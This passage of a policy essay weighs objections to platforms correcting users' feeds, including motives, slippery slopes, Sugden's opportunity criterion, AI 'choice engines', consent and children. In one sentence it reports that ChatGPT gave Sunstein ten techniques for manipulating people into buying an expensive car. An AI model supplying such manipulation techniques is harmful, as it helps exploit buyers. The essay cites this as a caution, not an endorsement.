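The suspicion about motives applies to platforms at least as much as to governments. A video service could demote every post that links to another site and say this protects users from distraction. Rizzo and Whitman suggest that milk producers might support ever tighter restrictions on soft drinks for similar reasons.

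Even people with nothing to gain may impose their own tastes. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked 303 participants in a Cologne laboratory to decide which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu offered these three options:

- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €2 today and €9 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

The participants, whom the researchers called choice architects, could remove up to two options, or leave the menu alone and send advice. Their pay did not depend on what they decided. Across four such menus, they removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time and the most patient one 5 per cent of the time. In 65 per cent of the cases where they removed something, they said the smaller menu was better for the other person.

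Present bias would be the usual justification for restricting impatient choices. To test it, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment on some menus by a week, so that no option offered immediate cash. The choice architects restricted other people's options just as much on these menus. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, whether or not it came from temptation.

In a laboratory experiment, participants who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on others. They also tended to assume, wrongly, that other people would choose much as they did. The pattern extended to real policies, with lighter drinkers more supportive of higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country. The sums were small and the participants were not platform designers, but there is no obvious reason why designers would be less likely to judge what is good for users by their own preferences.

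More encouragingly, choice architects restricted an impatient person more if that person reported regretting their impatience than if they were happy with it. People who impose their own ideals apparently still adjust when they learn what the other person thinks, which is a reason to show ranking designers what users themselves report.

The delayed payments also suggest a test for platforms. If users want as much gossip when they choose in the morning as when they choose in the evening, they show no sign of present bias. A team that demotes gossip anyway, without evidence of some other error, is probably imposing its own taste.

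The motive objection is a strong argument against letting a platform choose the standard, apply it and judge the results. It does not support ranking by engagement, because the same company with the same interests chose that ranking too.

### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

Robert Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, rejects the question of what would be best for Ruth. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should stop advising an imaginary planner and instead advise people themselves on arrangements that each could accept. He thinks people have reason to want opportunity, meaning the ability to get whatever they turn out to want, even if that changes from hour to hour. By this standard, removing an option never makes anyone better off.

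If Ruth plans at noon to be in bed by midnight, but at midnight wants to watch videos, a good service lets her act on either wish. A platform that locks the app at midnight takes away her chance to act on the second, and her gratitude the next morning doesn't justify that.

Participants in the 2020 experiment gave up money to keep a tool that could only reduce their later options, so some people evidently want less opportunity at certain times. Sugden can reply that the chance to buy such a tool is itself an opportunity. But once Ruth uses the tool at noon to make a binding plan, she has less freedom at midnight. We can't determine just by counting opportunities whether her freedom to bind herself at noon matters more than the freedom she loses at midnight.

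The criterion also gives little basis for preferring one order of posts to another. If Ruth can easily find any of the 1,700 posts, she has the same opportunities whether the feed puts gossip or woodworking first. Sugden's argument is therefore strong against deletion and against locks that users did not choose, but it barely applies to mild demotion. It strongly supports a good search box, a choice of rankings and the right to take one's contacts to another service.

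### From compulsive video to disfavoured speech

A mild correction might also lead to harsher ones. Rizzo and Whitman do not claim that this is inevitable, only that the first step makes later steps more likely. They give several reasons:

- **Vague terms make it hard to stop.** A butter knife resembles a steak knife, a steak knife resembles a dagger, and a dagger resembles a sword.
- **Later steps are cheaper.** Collecting a tax of $1.25 costs hardly more than collecting one of $1.00, because the tax office already exists.
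- **Existing rules look acceptable.** Busy voters and politicians treat the fact that a rule exists as evidence that rules of that kind are reasonable.
- **The people in charge change.** Those who promised to stop after the first step may not be there to decide on the second.

A platform might begin by demoting videos that keep people up later than they planned. Anger also keeps people scrolling, so the platform could start treating provocative posts as compulsive too. Provocative posts are often divisive, and a government can call almost any criticism of itself divisive. By then the platform would already have the classifiers and the staff, so adding a category would take little extra work.

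Glaeser offers cigarettes as an example. American policy started with the Surgeon General's report of 1964 and warnings on packets. Smoking fell, public opinion turned against it, and taxes, lawsuits and bans followed. But this doesn't show that the later steps were mistakes. If smokers overlook as much harm as Gruber and Kőszegi estimated, the early policy was too weak and the government was right to go further.

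Rizzo and Whitman see another example in Sunstein's own work. With Thaler, he first stressed measures that people could easily avoid, but in 2021 he defended fuel-economy rules that carmakers and buyers cannot waive. This is weak evidence about what governments will do, because it shows only that one scholar changed his emphasis.

The best reply is that the concept of an internality limits penalties on posts, because each penalty has to match a harm to the viewer that she failed to take into account. If she would choose a political video again the next morning, knowing how it affected her, the video carries no internality, no matter how divisive it is. Anyone who wants to demote it for the sake of others has to justify that openly as a way to limit harm to third parties.

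But a definition still has to be enforced, and few outsiders can check how a platform applies one. It would be safer to penalise features, such as autoplay or withheld endings, than subjects. The European Commission's case against TikTok is borderline, because its complaint concerns videos about sadness and body image, but giving more weight to users' explicit preferences would affect every subject equally. The extension objection is most serious when a government chooses which subjects to penalise, and least serious when a user does, because her choices affect only her own feed.

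### No ranking is neutral

Sunstein's general reply to critics of steering is that nobody can avoid it. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and whatever comes first will sell better. Likewise, some post has to be at the top of a feed, even if the order is chronological or random.

A feed needs an order, and every order does steer, but that can't justify any particular ranking. If it were enough to justify steering Ruth towards sleep, it would equally justify steering her towards an advertiser's trainers or a candidate for mayor. The reply also doesn't cover the harsher steps on the scale, such as a lock, because a feed can work without them.

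Rizzo and Whitman deny that influence always amounts to paternalism. The law can adopt the customary default without anyone choosing it for people's own good. A platform could similarly show the newest posts first simply because users expect it.

The reply does show that ranking by engagement has no special standing as the natural state of a feed. Defenders of engagement ranking have to compare its effects with those of a corrected ranking, just as supporters of a correction do. Glaeser himself accepts that some form of paternalism is often inevitable, and asks only whether we should encourage it.

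### Choice engines

Another reply is that a correction can follow the user's own aims. Sunstein proposes doing this with a "choice engine", software that asks people about their circumstances and preferences and then recommends options. Someone who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and has eight hours of battery life would get a short list. A choice engine could also rank cars as good, better and best, counting future running costs in full even if the buyer would neglect them.

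Sunstein wants these AI-powered engines to reduce internalities without treating everyone alike. He cites evidence that calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. Some households value reports on their energy use, while others would pay not to receive them. An engine could direct help only to the people who would benefit from it.

The proposal allows for a wide range of paternalism. A mildly paternalistic engine might only offer a menu or a recommendation. A moderate one would show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks before a bad choice, and a highly paternalistic one would block the choice or make it extremely difficult. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, because people care about different things, but he doesn't rule out mandates where internalities are large.

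Most of his examples are purchases that people make rarely and can think about. A feed is different, because nobody will read the reasons for each of 200 recommendations in an evening. A choice engine for feeds would have to ask users about the whole evening at a calm moment, propose a ranking and then apply it. This resembles the one-click list of news pages that Braghieri and colleagues tested on Facebook, but with more of the process automated.

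Sunstein himself worries that an engine may be as crude as a uniform rule if it knows only a person's age and income. AI models can also show human biases, and perhaps new ones that nobody has named. Above all, he worries that the people who design engines may want users' money or time. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques along with some remarks about ethics. He therefore wants legal protection against deception, hidden fees and options that are worse than others in every respect.

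Sunstein's later paper, *Liberal AI* (2026), argues that choice engines can also respect autonomy and dignity. The Cosmos Institute essay disputes this. An engine steers people towards what they would choose with enough information and no biases, but the engine itself has to decide what counts as a bias. As a user follows its advice, her wants move towards its model of her, and she experiences this as becoming more rational. Once her wants match the model, she can no longer use them to check whether the engine was right.

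The essay cites a study of high-school students as evidence that people lose abilities they delegate. Students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work, but 17 per cent lower on later exams without it. This is good evidence about learning a school subject but weak evidence about choosing videos, because few people choosing videos are trying to build a skill.

The worry that recommendations will change what people want is more serious, and it applies more to feeds than to cars because people use feeds every day. But existing feeds already influence what people want, and most never ask users what that is. A choice engine could at least ask users the same open questions every few months, without first showing them what it had inferred. If their answers moved steadily towards its earlier recommendations, outside researchers could investigate why.

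### Consent and opting out

Most of the objections are much weaker if a user agrees to a correction, understands it and can leave. But a platform can formally meet each of these conditions while giving users little real consent, understanding or freedom to leave.

A low rate of opting out is weak evidence that users consent to a correction. Few people use the time limits on their phones, although many want to use their phones less, and the same inertia would keep people in a correction they disliked. Sunstein makes this point about pension plans, where automatic enrolment can harm workers who would be better off outside the plan but never leave it. Rizzo and Whitman note that people may also stay because they read a default as advice from someone they trust. Asking each user to choose, with neither option preselected, gives better evidence of consent.

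When users can opt out also matters. If Ruth can switch off a late-night correction with one tap at midnight, it will fail on the nights it was meant for, but if she has to wait, the platform is restraining her. American law similarly gives older workers who waive their right to sue for age discrimination 21 days to consider the waiver and seven days to revoke it. Sunstein and Thaler count this rule as compatible with freedom of choice, while Rizzo and Whitman see it as a step towards coercion.

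If Ruth chooses a setting that delays any change to her feed until the next morning, she is binding herself. A platform that gives everyone the same delay without asking is being more paternalistic and needs stronger evidence. In both cases, she should be able to leave for good within a day.

### Children

Mill excluded children from his harm principle. A nine-year-old has no settled plan for the evening that a feed could be designed around, and letting her decide everything for herself would be neglect. Sugden's argument also fits her badly, since it applies to people who can take responsibility for their choices. A parent can consent for her and often knows how she sleeps and what upsets her, which makes part of the knowledge problem easier too.

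The case for correcting a child's feed is stronger in principle than the case for correcting an adult's, but the right size of the correction is less certain. Researchers usually measure an internality by comparing a person's plans with her behaviour, which makes little sense for a child who doesn't yet plan. Parents may also impose their own tastes, and companies can present almost any restriction as child protection.

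Age limits also raise the problem of vague boundaries. Rizzo and Whitman observe that no exact number of years separates a child from an adult. The law can still pick 18, but someone aged 17 and a half is much more like an 18-year-old than a nine-year-old. Controls that loosen each year would fit this gradual change better than a single cut-off. They would also address Mill's concern about judgement, because a teenager who sets her own limits at 16, with a parent able to step in, gets some practice before she has to manage alone.

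### When a correction is least open to objection

A correction for adults gives its critics least to object to when it meets these conditions:

- The user asked for it, or accepted it when someone put the choice to her at a calm moment.
- An experiment has found an error of fact, or a gap between what similar users choose in advance and what they do.
- It acts on features such as autoplay and leaves subjects and opinions alone.
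- It starts near the bottom of the range of estimates.
- She can find out what it demoted, reach those posts by searching and switch it off by the next day.
- Someone who earns nothing from her viewing checks the results, and the correction ends if users do not turn out to prefer it.

If a woman decides one Sunday that autoplay should stop after eleven on weeknights, and can change her mind on Monday, her setting meets nearly all of these conditions without further safeguards. A platform that sets the same default for every adult would need trial results and a prompt asking each user to keep or change it. A platform that demoted gossip after eleven without telling anyone would fail at least three of the conditions, even if most of its users slept better.
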